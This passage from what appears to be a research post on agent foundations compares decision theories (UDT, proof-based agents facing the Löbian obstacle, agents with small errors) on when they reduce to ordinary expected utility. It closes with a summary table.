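UDT may not always reduce to evidential decision theory when there is nothing to observe. In the medical case, where evidential decision theory seems to recommend against smoking, AlephNeil argues that UDT would smoke, because an agent that chooses its own code can disregard the gene's earlier influence on that code. A commenter who otherwise praised the post thought this way of reaching the right answer "seems like cheating". The objection has some force, since a real agent may not be able to erase such an influence. What UDT reduces to therefore depends partly on how one describes the problem.

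### Limits that are not smooth

A proof-based agent with no successor raises no special difficulty in the register example, as long as it also doesn't reason about its own choice. If it does, Emmy's trouble with the five-dollar bill returns. Otherwise it finds the right pair and writes it down, as it should under expected utility theory. The whole Löbian obstacle appears once the agent builds a single successor that uses the same theory, so having fewer equally strong successors doesn't help unless there are none.

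Making the handover unlikely doesn't help either. Suppose a random device hands control to the successor once in a million runs. Even if the successor always wrote a wrong pair, the expected loss would be a tenth of a cent, and it would shrink towards zero as the handover became rarer. An expected utility maximiser would accept that risk for any benefit worth more. The proof-based agent needs a proof that the 1,000-dollar loss never happens, so it refuses at every probability above zero. This demand for certainty is one reason to prefer theories of trust based on probability.

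Small errors can produce a jump even for an agent that reasons with probabilities. Tětek and colleagues show that their result for agents with a tolerance of $\epsilon$ includes Everitt and colleagues' goal-preservation theorem as the case where $\epsilon$ is zero. In that case, the bound makes the average loss zero at every step. Because the original policy is optimal, no single loss can be negative, so there is no loss after any sequence of percepts the agent might see.

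At any fixed step $t$, the bound $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ shrinks to zero as the tolerance $\epsilon$ does. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a tolerance of about 0.001 keeps the average loss at step 45 below 0.1. The same guarantee requires a tolerance of about 3 millionths at step 100 and less than a ten-billionth at step 200. If the agent runs forever, no tolerance above zero is small enough, because the bound eventually rises to the largest possible loss. Since the bound is close to the best possible, this difference between zero tolerance and even a tiny positive one is not just the result of a loose bound.

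A designer can therefore rely on the ordinary theory if the agent is accurate enough, but only if the designer knows how long the agent will run. Even when the running time is unknown, the limit is smooth for someone who really does discount the future as heavily as the agent does.

The draft *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* has a smoother limit, since setting its error $\varepsilon$ to zero restores Demski and colleagues' original assumption and conclusion. But the result covers only one decision about one modification, so errors cannot grow over successive steps.

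| Theory | What one removes or takes to a limit | What remains | Ordinary theory recovered? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic value function | Modifying actions | The standard value function | Yes, exactly | Published remark, with the derivation above |
| Ignorant and hedonistic value functions | Modifying actions | The standard value function | Yes, exactly | Derivation above |
| Logical induction | Limits on thinking time | Coherent probabilities | Only in the limit | Published theorems |
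| Agents with a reflective oracle | The world's calls to the oracle | Causal expected utility | Yes, apart from how ties are broken | Special case of a published theorem |
| UDT 1.0 | Effects of a choice on other branches | Updating, with evidential expected utility | Yes | Published condition, with the derivation above |
| UDT in Newcomb's problem | Modifying actions | Taking one box | Not causal decision theory | Derivation above |
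| Proof-based agents | All successors | Acting on proofs about outcomes | Yes with none, but not with one equal successor | Derivation above, using Löb's theorem |
| Agents with small errors, at a fixed step | The errors | Behaviour that is optimal by the original goal | Yes, smoothly | Published theorem |
| Agents with small errors, running forever | The errors | The largest possible loss in the worst case, until the error is exactly zero | Only at zero | Derived from a published bound |
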